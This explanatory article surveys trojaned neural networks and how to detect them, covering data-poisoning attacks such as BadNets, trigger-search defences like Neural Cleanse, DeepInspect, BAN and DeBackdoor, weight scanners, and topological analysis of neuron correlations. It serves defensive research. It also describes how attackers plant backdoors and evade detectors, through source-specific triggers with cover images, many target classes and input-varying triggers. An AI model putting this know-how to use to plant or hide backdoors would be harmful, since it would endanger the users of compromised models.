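# Topological and data-reconstruction methods for detecting trojaned neural networks, compared with trigger search

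## Trojaned networks and three ways to look for them

A trojaned neural network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does something an attacker chose when its input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger. The trigger and the hidden behaviour it activates together make up a backdoor, and researchers use "backdoored model" and "trojaned model" interchangeably. In an early demonstration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign classifier to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a small sticker appeared on it. When they photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

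Such networks are hard to find because the person checking one usually did not train it and does not know the trigger. Three lines of research bear on the problem. One studies the shape of the correlations between a network's neurons, one recovers training data from a classifier's weights, and one searches for the trigger itself. Researchers developed the correlation method and the trigger search to find trojans. Data recovery began as a study of privacy, and its use against trojans is still mostly an inference.

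### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes a small greyscale image as input and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. The label is the digit with the highest score. Between the input and the output are layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that image. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the scores fit the labels of the training images as closely as possible.

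Now suppose an attacker wants a 9 with a white patch in one corner to come out as a 0, an example that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, use to introduce the problem. The attacker takes some training images of 9s, stamps the patch on them, labels the stamped images 0, and mixes them into the training set. Each of these is a poisoned example, and 0 is the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The stamping follows a simple formula:

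x̃ = (1 − m)x + mδ

Here x is the original image, δ is the content of the patch, m is a mask that marks the patch's position, and x̃ is the triggered image. The formula applies pixel by pixel. In the corner m is 1, so the patch's pixel replaces the original, and everywhere else m is 0, so the image is unchanged. A mask value between 0 and 1 gives a half-transparent trigger, which is harder to spot by eye.

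The network then trains as usual on the clean and poisoned examples together. To fit all the labels, it must classify a plain 9 as 9 and a stamped 9 as 0, so it learns weights that react to the patch.

Accuracy is the share of clean test images that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images for which the network gives the output the attacker wants. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) computes this rate on triggered test images from every class except the target class. An attacker wants a high success rate and accuracy no worse than a model without a backdoor would have.

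Both are easy to achieve. Gu and colleagues poisoned networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the error was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than an unpoisoned network's, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. On triggered images, the networks failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. Poisoning 10% of the training data was enough, and later attacks needed far fewer poisoned images. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites one that used as few as 115 and succeeded 86.3% of the time.

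Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a trojan, because the test images are clean and a trojaned network behaves like a normal one on clean images. The attack success rate would reveal it, but measuring that rate requires the trigger. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Even a defender who knew that the patch was three pixels by three, and knew its exact position, would have to search 256⁹ possible patterns at 256 shades of grey, or about 5 × 10²¹.

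### Triggers for every class and triggers for one

The digit example leaves something open. The attacker stamped only 9s, so what happens to a stamped 3?

A trigger added to images from one class may well work on images from other classes too. Tang and colleagues tested this on traffic signs. They added a box-shaped trigger to 200 images from a single class, gave them the target label, and trained a network with these images as 0.5% of its training data. The trigger worked on 99.6% of images from that class and 54.6% of images across all classes. With 2,000 poisoned images, the success rate across all classes rose to 67.1% when the images came from one class and 95.8% when they came from ten, so the variety of classes mattered more than the number of images. The trigger also worked on at least 98.7% of random images that belonged to no class. Apparently the network associates the trigger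 itself with the target class, largely regardless of the rest of the image.

An attacker who wants the trigger to work only on 9s therefore needs an extra step. Tang and colleagues added "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. In the digit example, these would include stamped 3s labelled 3 and stamped 7s labelled 7. To fit all its labels, the network now has to use both the patch and the rest of the image. A small number of cover images is enough. With 2% of the traffic-sign data poisoned and another 0.1% used as cover, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the chosen class and on only 12.1% of triggered images from the others.

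A trigger that works on only one source class is harder to detect than one that works on every class. A defender can recognise a pattern that turns every digit into a 0 by trying it on a handful of assorted digits, but won't recognise one that works only on 9s without testing 9s separately. Many defences, including the best-known early ones, assume that the trigger works on every class.

### Four questions about a suspect model

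Someone who suspects the digit classifier can ask four separate things about it:

- Is this model trojaned? The answer is yes or no, or a score that expresses a degree of suspicion.
- What is the trigger? Here, a white patch in a corner.
- What is the target class? Here, 0.
- Which training data caused it? Here, the stamped 9s that the attacker labelled 0.

Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. A method can correctly detect a trojan without revealing what the trigger looks like. The owner can then discard the model but cannot filter out triggered inputs. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues therefore treat detecting a backdoor and identifying its target label as a separate goal from reconstructing the trigger. Identifying the poisoned data is most useful to whoever collected it, since they can delete those examples and retrain. There may be no poisoned data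 to find, because an attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a network's weights or architecture directly.

It can be hard to tell whether a network has been trojaned at all, because untampered networks also make mistakes and have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that produce a wrong label. Wang and colleagues distinguish triggers from adversarial alterations by noting that a trigger works on many images, whereas an adversarial alteration fits only one. But some adversarial alterations also work on many images. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on trojan detection, describe false positives as a major issue throughout, because a patch that reliably caused errors could be a planted trigger or a weakness that had arisen without tampering.

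Researchers usually grade detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged as the alarm threshold moves. AUC is also the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a detector scores two trojaned models at 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean models at 0.6 and 0.1, it correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, for an AUC of 0.75.

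An alarm from a detector with a good AUC can still be weak evidence that a particular downloaded model is trojaned. AUC does not depend on how common trojaned models are, but the probability that an alarm is correct does. Reese and colleagues evaluated detectors on collections in which roughly half the models were trojaned. When they ran such detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Suppose 10 models in 10,000 are trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. It will flag 9 trojaned models and 999 clean ones, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false.

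### What a defender has to work with

Guo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker who can plant a backdoor. Attackers with full control train the network themselves and hand it over, while attackers with partial control can only slip examples into data that an honest party collects. That party can inspect the data, but the user of the finished model cannot, and in both cases the user receives weights that perform well on clean inputs. Retraining the model for a new purpose does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues took a trojaned classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish ones, the new network labelled 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 61.6% of images with the old trigger.

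Defenders may have any of four things to go on, and the methods differ a good deal in which they need.

The weights are the one of these that a defender is most certain to have for a downloaded model, because they are what the user downloads. With the weights, a defender can read every activation and calculate how each pixel affects each score. Someone who can only send inputs to a model on a company's server and read the outputs can do neither.

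The defender usually has a few clean inputs too. Anyone who plans to use a digit classifier, for example, can find some images of digits. Wang and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both assume that the defender has the model and a modest number of clean, correctly labelled images.

Reference models, which the defender knows to be clean or trojaned, do not come with the downloaded model. The defender has to train them or find a public collection similar enough to the suspect model for a meaningful comparison. This takes an afternoon for a small digit classifier but may be infeasible for a large language model.

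The training set is often missing. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, hosts more than two million of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads there in 2022 and 39% in 2025. Most models on the platform also don't have a large company behind them. Hugging Face (2026) reports that industry's share of development there fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025. Disclosure helps only if it is honest, and an attacker who trained the model has good reason to publish the clean images and leave out the stamped 9s.

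The defender usually has the weights, a few clean inputs and perhaps some reference models, but no trustworthy training set.

### Correlations, training data and triggers

In the topological approach, Zheng and colleagues feed a set of images through a network and record how strongly each neuron responds to each image. They treat two neurons as connected if their activations are highly correlated, meaning that they rise and fall together, even if no direct connection joins them. This gives a web of stronger and weaker ties among all the neurons. They then use topology, the mathematics of connectedness and holes, to describe which neurons cluster together and where chains of tied neurons close into loops. Trojaned networks can be expected to look different because a few pixels in a corner have to override everything else in the image, so some neurons near the output must depend closely on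 some near the input. The approach is meant to determine whether a network is trojaned, and it needs reference models to establish what an ordinary shape looks like.

Data reconstruction means recovering actual training examples from a trained model. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) do this for classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*. Under certain conditions, a classifier's final weights satisfy a set of equations that involve the training images, so they search for images that solve the equations. The method needs the weights but no clean inputs or reference models. Their concern was privacy, since someone with a medical device might extract patients' records from the model inside it. The same method might also help detect trojans. If it recovered the stamped 9s along with the label 0, the defender would have the trigger, the target class and the poisoned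 training examples. More evidence supports this idea in language models, where researchers have used leaked training data to recover triggers.

Data reconstruction differs from model inversion, an older technique that adjusts an input until the network gives some class the highest possible score. Inversion for the class 0 tends to produce a typical 0, or an image with some features of one. As Haim and colleagues point out, such images resemble the training data but are not samples from it. This may be only a difference of degree for privacy, but it is decisive when looking for poisoned examples. A 9 stamped with the trigger and labeled 0 is very unlike a typical 0, so inversion is unlikely to recover it.

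Trigger search, also known as trigger inversion or reverse engineering, takes the formula for a triggered input and treats the mask m and the pattern δ as unknowns. Starting from an arbitrary guess, a computer adjusts both until the network assigns the stamped clean images to a candidate class, then repeats the search for the other classes. Wang and colleagues gave the approach its best-known form. It needs only the weights and a few clean inputs, which the user of a downloaded model generally has, and a successful search yields a pattern and the class it leads to. However, some pattern will always succeed, even on a network with no trojan, because a patch large enough to cover the whole image can simply paste a 0 over a 9. The defender therefore needs a way to tell a planted shortcut from a change that would fool any classifier.

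## How Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, distinguishes a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness by its size. In a clean digit classifier, a single change that turns every digit into a 0 has to be large, because it must work even on digits that look little like a 0, such as 4s and 7s. If the classifier has a backdoor for class 0, a small patch in the corner is enough. Attackers also have a reason to keep the patch small, since people notice large ones. So if a much smaller change is enough to move inputs into one class than into the others, that class is probably a target.

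### The search for each label

For a candidate class t, a computer looks for the mask m and pattern δ that minimise this sum over the defender's clean images x:

ℓ(t, f((1 − m)x + mδ)) + λ|m|

Here f is the network and (1 − m)x + mδ is the stamped image. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, which is near zero when the network confidently assigns the stamped image to class t and rises as that confidence falls. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so for an opaque patch it equals the number of pixels covered, such as 16 for a four-by-four square. The number λ sets the weight given to mask size.

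The size penalty keeps the mask from covering the whole image, but minimizing the penalty alone would produce an empty mask. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to make the mask as small as possible while the pattern still sends more than 99% of the clean images to class t.

Each mask value can be anything between 0 and 1, so the sum changes smoothly as the mask changes. The computer calculates how a small change to each mask value and each pixel of the pattern would change the sum, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed. Running the search once for each digit gives ten masks.

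### How small is too small

Suppose the ten masks have sizes 15, 60, 62, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74 and 76. The median is 67. The distances from the median are 52, 7, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and gives 7.4. The anomaly index of each mask is then

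index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The smallest mask has an anomaly index of 52 / 7.4, or about 7. This is above the threshold of 2, so the defender flags that mask's class as a target. The next smallest mask, at 60, has an index of only 0.9. The defender ignores unusually large masks, because a class that is hard to reach isn't suspicious.

The rule uses medians because an outlier barely changes them. The mask of size 15 raises the standard deviation of these ten numbers to 16.6, so it lies only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

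Wang and colleagues describe any value with an index above 2 as having more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. This figure is generous because it relies on a normal distribution and applies to one label at a time, whereas a defender checks every label. If mask sizes were exactly normal, about 2.3% of ordinary labels would fall that far below the median. A clean network with ten classes would then have roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm, and one with 43 classes would have more than a 60% chance. Real mask sizes need not be normal, so only experiments can show how well the threshold works.

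### Tests on six trojaned networks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks. They trained four themselves using the BadNets attack, poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The other two were face-recognition networks from the creators of a different attack, who designed each trigger to excite particular neurons strongly. Each of the six triggers worked on at least 97% of images.

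| Network | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

The anomaly index was above 3 for every trojaned network and below 2 for every clean counterpart. Neural Cleanse flagged the true target class each time, but it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square. Six networks are a small sample, and all six had the kind of trigger that the method assumes.

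In the four BadNets networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the planted trigger. In the other two networks, it appeared elsewhere, looked different and was far smaller, but it still caused inputs to be classified as the target class. The search had found a shortcut to that class that the attacker may not have known about.

The difference between the recovered pattern and the attacker's trigger matters when repairing the network. In the Trojan Square network, Wang and colleagues disabled the neurons that responded most to the recovered pattern. That pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Retraining worked better. They stamped the recovered pattern on some clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network on them for a single pass. Afterwards, the attacker's trigger succeeded no more than 6.7% of the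 time in any of the six networks.

### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that the trigger is small, fixed and effective on images from any class, that there are few target classes, and that the network has few enough labels to search one by one. Wang and colleagues tested several of these limits, including trigger size. They gradually enlarged a white square trigger on traffic sign images of 32 by 32 pixels. Once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, its mask was no longer unusually small. The limit was 18% of the image for digits. It was 39% for YouTube Face, because ordinary masks are also larger when there are more classes.

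An attacker can also defeat the outlier rule by planting many backdoors. Suppose half the classes in the digit example had their own triggers, with masks of 15, 16, 17, 18 and 19 in place of the five smallest. The median would drop to 43.5, the scaled deviation would rise to 40, and the smallest mask would have an index of 0.7. In the traffic-sign network, detection became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered the correct triggers, and someone looking at the patterns could have recognised them.

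Triggers that vary with the input are a more serious problem, because Neural Cleanse searches for one mask and one pattern that work on every image. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on networks that classify small colour photographs into ten classes, with 20 networks for each attack. It flagged all 20 with a fixed patch and all 20 with a translucent image blended into the photograph. It flagged 11 of the 20 trojaned with WaNet, which slightly warps the image. It flagged none of those trojaned with IAD, which generates a different pattern for each image, or with BppAttack, which subtly reduces the number of colour shades. It raised no false alarms on 20 clean networks.

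Neural Cleanse also tends to miss source-specific triggers, because its search requires a pattern that works on nearly all the clean images. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports detection rates for both kinds of trigger, mostly taken from an earlier paper. Neural Cleanse detected 90% of trojaned photograph classifiers and all the trojaned traffic-sign classifiers when the patch worked on every class, but only 7% and 21% when it worked on a single source class.

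To look for source-specific triggers, Neural Cleanse can search each pair of source and target classes separately, using only images from the source class. Wang and colleagues found a planted source-specific trigger in a digit classifier this way. This takes 90 searches instead of 10, which is manageable for digits. But on YouTube Face, one search took 14.6 seconds and scanning all 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours. At the same speed, scanning every pair would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer approach that might reduce the extra computation, but leave testing it to future work.

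Even the ordinary scan can take up to 17 days for the most complex face-recognition networks, according to Wang and colleagues. To save time, they stop every search early, then finish only the 100 most suspicious searches and another 100 chosen at random to estimate the usual mask size. On YouTube Face, this reduced the time to 1.3 hours and still identified the target class. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that Neural Cleanse needs more than eight days for one model with 250 classes.

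Clean networks can also cause false alarms, because some of their classes are unusually easy to reach. When Popovic and colleagues searched for patches in clean digit classifiers, the results favoured class 8, since a few extra strokes turn many digits into an 8. They found a similarly vulnerable class in clean networks on two of their three other datasets. Wang and colleagues argue that these false alarms are still useful as warnings that a class is vulnerable. That argument is reasonable for someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier, but the warning doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the network.

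### DeepInspect and missing clean data

Neural Cleanse also needs clean images, which a defender may not have if, for instance, the training data were medical records or private photographs. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) generates substitutes by model inversion. The substitutes do not have to be real training images, because the trigger search only requires inputs that the network assigns to various classes.

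Chen and colleagues then train a second network, a generator, which takes random noise and a class number and outputs a trigger pattern to add to the substitute images. Its training loss has three parts. Two favour patterns that make the suspect network assign the altered image to the chosen class with high confidence, and the third penalises the pattern's size once it exceeds a limit. A single generator serves all the classes, so the method does not search separately for each label. The last step is an outlier test much like Neural Cleanse's, with the same threshold of 2, except that it calculates the typical deviation only from values below the median.

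Chen and colleagues tested DeepInspect on five trojaned networks, including one for photographs in 1,000 classes and the two 2,622-class face-recognition networks that Wang and colleagues had used. The trojaned networks scored between 3.15 and 6.91 and the clean ones below 2. For a fair comparison, they also ran Neural Cleanse on the inverted images. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed square triggers 2, 12 and 16 pixels wide, while DeepInspect caught every size tested. Neural Cleanse had handled triggers in the 12-pixel range with real images, so the use of inverted images may partly explain that miss. With real clean data, the two methods performed about equally well.

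DeepInspect was slower than Neural Cleanse on digits and traffic signs but 5.3 times faster with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster with 2,622. It was also better at detecting backdoors in which one trigger led at random to any of several classes, though it succeeded with three or five target classes and failed with seven. Chen and colleagues call the method black-box because it uses the network's confidence scores but not its internals. However, training a generator against a network normally requires the network's gradients, which must be calculated from its weights or estimated with a great many queries.

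### Searching among internal features

A warp that looks different on every photograph may still have a consistent effect deeper in the network. Several later methods therefore search the network's internal features, the activations that feed its final layers, instead of pixels. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, BTI-DBF. It starts with clean images, whose correct labels the defender knows, and uses them to choose a mask that divides the features into two groups. The network should classify clean images correctly from the first group and incorrectly from the second, which should contain whatever the backdoor uses. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the second group changes as much as possible and the first as little as possible. It doesn't need to guess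 a target class, so it avoids the scan over labels.

BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds per network on the ten-class photographs. Xu, Huang and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of six attacks to measure how often BTI-DBF correctly identified the target class. It did so in every trial for five attacks and in 98% of trials for BppAttack. Neural Cleanse did so in only 16% to 18% of trials for WaNet, IAD and BppAttack.

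But every network in that experiment was trojaned, so it tested only whether the method could find the target of a known backdoor. When Xu, Liu and colleagues used BTI-DBF to decide whether a network was trojaned, it flagged 19 of 20 networks with IAD and all 20 with BppAttack, but only 5 of 20 with an ordinary BadNets patch and none of 20 with a blended trigger. They traced the failure to the feature mask, whose size the objective doesn't limit. The search can therefore assign almost every feature to the first group and leave almost nothing to examine in the second. Adding a size penalty, as Neural Cleanse does for pixels, raised detection to 18 of 20 for BadNets and all 20 for the blended trigger. Even then, they found that a simple patch affects the internal features less than the more elaborate attacks do. That would explain why some newer methods do worse than Neural Cleanse on BadNets,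 the oldest attack.

Xu, Liu and colleagues' method, BAN, combines the corrected mask with small changes to the network's weights, chosen to cause as many errors on clean images as possible. The errors spread over many classes in a clean network but tend to fall on the target class in a trojaned one, because the changes activate the backdoor's shortcut. Across three architectures, with five attacks and clean networks for each, BAN was right 97.2% of the time and Neural Cleanse 60.6%. They also tried an attack whose trigger varies with the image and works only on images from chosen source classes. Neural Cleanse caught none of those networks, while BAN detected the backdoor.

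### Image trigger search in 2025 and 2026

A well-tuned search works well on fixed triggers. Reese and colleagues report that one team's trigger inversion reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 in the US programme's early image-classification rounds. Triggers with several parts are harder to find, according to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of backdoors built into a network's structure.

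DeBackdoor extends the search to models that a defender can only query. Without the weights, the defender can't compute gradients, so Popovic and colleagues use simulated annealing. The search starts from a random trigger, makes a small random change to its pixels, position or shape, and keeps the change if the trigger improves. Early on, it also often keeps changes that make the trigger worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a trigger that no small change would improve. It does this less often as the search continues.

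The attack success rate is a poor guide for such a search, because a slight improvement usually flips no labels and leaves the rate unchanged. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. For each stamped image, let d be the probability the network gives the target class minus the highest probability it gives any other. The image then scores

1 / (1 + e^(−kd))

where k is a constant, and the trigger's score is the average over a small batch of clean images. They found 32 images sufficient. Each label is judged by its own score and not by comparison with the others, so a network with many target classes poses no special difficulty.

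On a public collection of 2,000 clean and trojaned networks, DeBackdoor achieved an AUC of 1 for every combination of dataset and trigger type except patches on digits, where the AUC was 0.9. Some of those patches were ten pixels square, large enough to turn one digit into another, so the search could find equally effective patches for clean networks. When patches worked on only one source class, DeBackdoor detected 88% of the trojaned photograph classifiers and all the trojaned traffic-sign classifiers, with false-positive rates of 4% and 2%, respectively.

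These results depend on the defender knowing what kind of trigger to look for, because the search needs a template, such as a patch, a blend or a warp. Popovic and colleagues compare this to antivirus software, which can miss an attack that is not in its database. For the larger networks, a patch search takes about a minute per label on one graphics processor, so the total time still grows with the number of classes.

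Choosing a threshold can also be difficult. For warped images, Popovic and colleagues flag a network when its best trigger scores above 95%. Traffic-sign networks trojaned with LIRA, an attack that adds faint, learned noise, averaged as little as 59%, compared with 10% for clean ones. The scores still separated trojaned from clean networks perfectly (an AUC of 1), but a 95% threshold would have missed many of the trojaned ones.

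Researchers are also adapting trigger search to newer image models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) inspects CLIP, a model that matches images to text, after an outside company has tuned its prompts for a customer. It searches for a faint trigger for each class, using about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's intended task instead of clean data.

The strongest recent detection results come from a method that does not search for a trigger. Yu and colleagues examine only the weights and biases of the final layer, where a backdoor tends to leave unusual values for the target class, and compare them with a profile of clean networks. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 trojaned models and 20 types of trigger, their scanner detected 97.17% of trojaned models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model. The earlier methods they tested detected less than 65%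 of trojaned models. The scanner identifies a target class but does not recover a trigger. If 10 of 10,000 models were trojaned, it would flag about 105, of which roughly nine in ten would be clean. A defender could then run the slower trigger search on just the flagged models.

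## Topological detection from correlations between neurons

Yu and colleagues scan the weights of a network's final layer for signs of a backdoor. Zheng and colleagues also don't search for the trigger, but they examine how neurons throughout the network behave. Their use of correlations follows the neuroscience saying "neurons that fire together, wire together".

Most earlier topological studies of neural networks used the physical connections as their graph, which cannot show a relationship between an early layer and a late one. In 2020, Corneanu, Escalera and Martinez built graphs from correlations between neurons to estimate a network's test error without a test set. Zheng and colleagues later applied the idea to trojan detection and tried to trace their findings to particular neurons.

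### From activations to distances

The method begins with a set of n images. The network processes each one, and a computer records the activation of every neuron, which gives a list of n numbers per neuron. For neurons i and j with activations a₁, …, aₙ and b₁, …, bₙ, the Pearson correlation is

ρᵢⱼ = Σ(aₗ − ā)(bₗ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₗ − ā)² · Σ(bₗ − b̄)²)

where ā and b̄ are the two averages. If one neuron's activations on four images are 0, 1, 0, 1 and another's are 0, 2, 0, 2, their correlation is 1, because they rise and fall together. A neuron with activations 1, 0, 1, 0 has a correlation of −1 with both.

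The distance between two neurons is then 1 − ρ, which is 0 for neurons that move exactly together, 1 for uncorrelated neurons and 2 for exact opposites. The method therefore places two neurons as far apart as possible if one always switches off when the other switches on, even though they depend on each other as much as two neurons that always switch on together.

The distances also depend on the images. A neuron that reacts only to the trigger looks inactive on clean images but may correlate strongly with the output on images stamped with the trigger. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran their experiments twice, once with stamped images and once without.

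### Pieces, loops and persistence

A threshold then rises from 0. When it reaches the distance between two neurons, a link joins them. When three neurons are all linked to one another, a filled triangle appears between them. This growing structure is a Vietoris–Rips filtration.

At the start, every neuron is usually a separate piece. Each link between two pieces merges them, until a single piece remains. Links can also form a loop. Suppose four neurons form a square with sides of length 0.2 and diagonals of length 0.8. At 0.2, the four sides appear and form a loop, which is empty because no three of the neurons are all linked to each other. At 0.8, the diagonals appear, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears. Three neurons alone never form a loop, because the triangle fills as soon as its last side appears.

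Persistent homology records these thresholds by tracking each piece and loop across all thresholds. At any single threshold, the numbers of pieces and unfilled loops are the structure's first two Betti numbers, which count holes of each dimension, as *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains. The persistence of the square's loop is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

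A persistence diagram plots each piece or loop as a point, with the threshold at which it appeared on the horizontal axis and the threshold at which it disappeared on the vertical. Points near the diagonal represent pieces or loops that lasted only briefly and may be noise. The lecture slides *Detection of Trojan Attacks to Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, 2021), by one of the paper's authors, point out that a loop far above the diagonal has strong correlations along its length and weak ones across the middle.

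A computer finds the thresholds with a form of Gaussian elimination. It sorts all the neurons, links and triangles by the threshold at which they appear and builds a table of 0s and 1s. Each link's column has 1s in the rows of its two neurons, and each triangle's column has 1s in the rows of its three links. Working from left to right, the computer adds earlier columns to later ones, with 1 + 1 counting as 0, until no two columns have their lowest 1 in the same row. If the lowest 1 remaining in a triangle's column is in a particular link's row, that link closed a loop and that triangle filled it.

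### An example with eight neurons

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the idea with two tiny networks whose weights they chose by hand. The inputs are points on a plane. Ordinary points form two clusters, at the lower left and lower right, and the network has to tell left from right. The trigger moves a point upwards, so triggered points form two more clusters, at the upper left and upper right. The attacker wants the network to give these points the opposite label.

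Each network has two hidden layers of four neurons each, and each neuron outputs either 1 or 0. In the clean network, two neurons in the first layer detect points on the right and two detect points on the left. The second layer copies the first. In the trojaned network, the first layer has one detector each for right, left, up and down. The second layer combines these into one detector for each corner, because the label depends on both horizontal and vertical position.

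Zheng and colleagues feed both networks equal numbers of points from each of the four clusters. In the clean network, the eight neurons fall into two groups of four. Neurons in the same group are identical, so their distance is 0, and neurons in different groups are opposites, so their distance is 2. The diagram has two pieces that merge at 2, and no loops.

In the trojaned network, the right detector is active for half the points, the upper-right detector for a quarter, and both for a quarter. Their covariance is 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and their variances are 1/4 and 3/16. Their correlation is therefore (1/8) / √(3/64) = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and their distance is about 0.42. The same calculation gives the other distances.

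| Pair of neurons | Example | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side and a corner on that side | right, upper right | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring sides | right, up | 0 | 1 |
| Two corners | upper right, lower right | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| Side and a corner on the opposite side | right, upper left | −0.58 | 1.58 |
| Two opposite sides | right, left | −1 | 2 |

At a threshold of 0.42, each corner detector links to the two side detectors that feed it. The eight links form a ring: right, upper right, up, upper left, left, lower left, down, lower right, and back to right. At a threshold of 1, neighbouring side detectors link and fill the small triangles at the corners, but the middle of the ring stays empty. At 1.33, all four corner detectors link to one another, and their triangles fill the middle. The loop lasts from 0.423 to 1.333, a persistence of 0.911.

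Zheng and colleagues state that the bottleneck distance between the two networks' loop diagrams is at least 0.9. This distance measures how far points must move to match the two diagrams. Each point moves either to a point in the other diagram or to the diagonal, where loops have zero persistence. The length of a move is the larger of the changes in the point's two coordinates, and the bottleneck distance is the length of the longest move in the matching that makes that longest move as short as possible. The clean network has no loops, so the trojaned network's single point has to move to the diagonal. The shortest such move raises 0.423 and lowers 1.333 until they meet at 0.878, which changes each coordinate by 0.455, so the bottleneck distance is 0.455 rather than at least 0.9.

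The stated 0.9 therefore matches the loop's persistence but is about twice the bottleneck distance as Zheng and colleagues define it. Their published version also allows measures of correlation that do not subtract the averages. With the simplest of these, the loop lasts from 0.29 to 1 and the bottleneck distance falls to 0.35. The example's main point holds despite the error, because one network has a clear loop and the other has none.

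The result shows that there exist a clean network and a trojaned network with different topology, but not that training produces them. A clean network would have the same loop if it contained the four corner detectors but ignored them at the output. If the four clusters' labels were correct in the training data, a network trained on that data could even have exactly the trojaned network's weights. The loop comes from combining two directions to choose a label, which a legitimate task may also require.

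### The test on 140 trained networks

To see what training produces in practice, Zheng and colleagues trained 70 ResNet-18s, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on clean MNIST digits and another 70 on poisoned ones. They then fed all 140 networks the poisoned dataset, including the stamped images, and compared the persistence diagrams.

The average threshold at which pieces merged was lower in the trojaned networks than in the clean ones, so their neurons were more strongly correlated overall. The most persistent loop also lasted longer on average in the trojaned networks. Both differences were significant at the 99% level. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a trojaned network uses spare capacity to learn the trigger, which makes more neurons active and links them through intermediate neurons.

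Two groups of networks can overlap a lot even when their averages differ significantly. Chen describes the distribution of greatest persistence among trojaned networks as having two peaks, with only some of the networks showing highly persistent loops. A detector that relied on this measurement alone would miss many of the trojaned networks without such loops.

Some of the difference might also come from exposure to the patch during training rather than from a backdoor, since the trojaned networks were exposed to it thousands of times and the clean networks never were. Networks trained on stamped digits with their correct labels would be a good control, because they would have the same kind of exposure but no backdoor. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on clean images with small random changes to the pixels, and both differences remained significant. This result makes exposure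 to the patch a less likely explanation, and it is more relevant to defenders, who don't have the stamped images.

### Links between shallow and deep layers

Zheng and colleagues attribute the loops to a close dependence they expected between neurons in the shallow layers, near the input, and neurons in the deep layers, near the output. They call these dependencies short cuts and compare them to a reflex arc, the nerve pathway that pulls a hand off a hot stove before the brain processes the pain.

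In the plots, the most persistent loop of a trojaned network contained a strong link between a shallow and a deep layer. The loops of clean networks hardly ever did. The link is only a correlation, and the signal may still pass through every layer in between, so the plot does not show that there is a separate pathway someone could cut.

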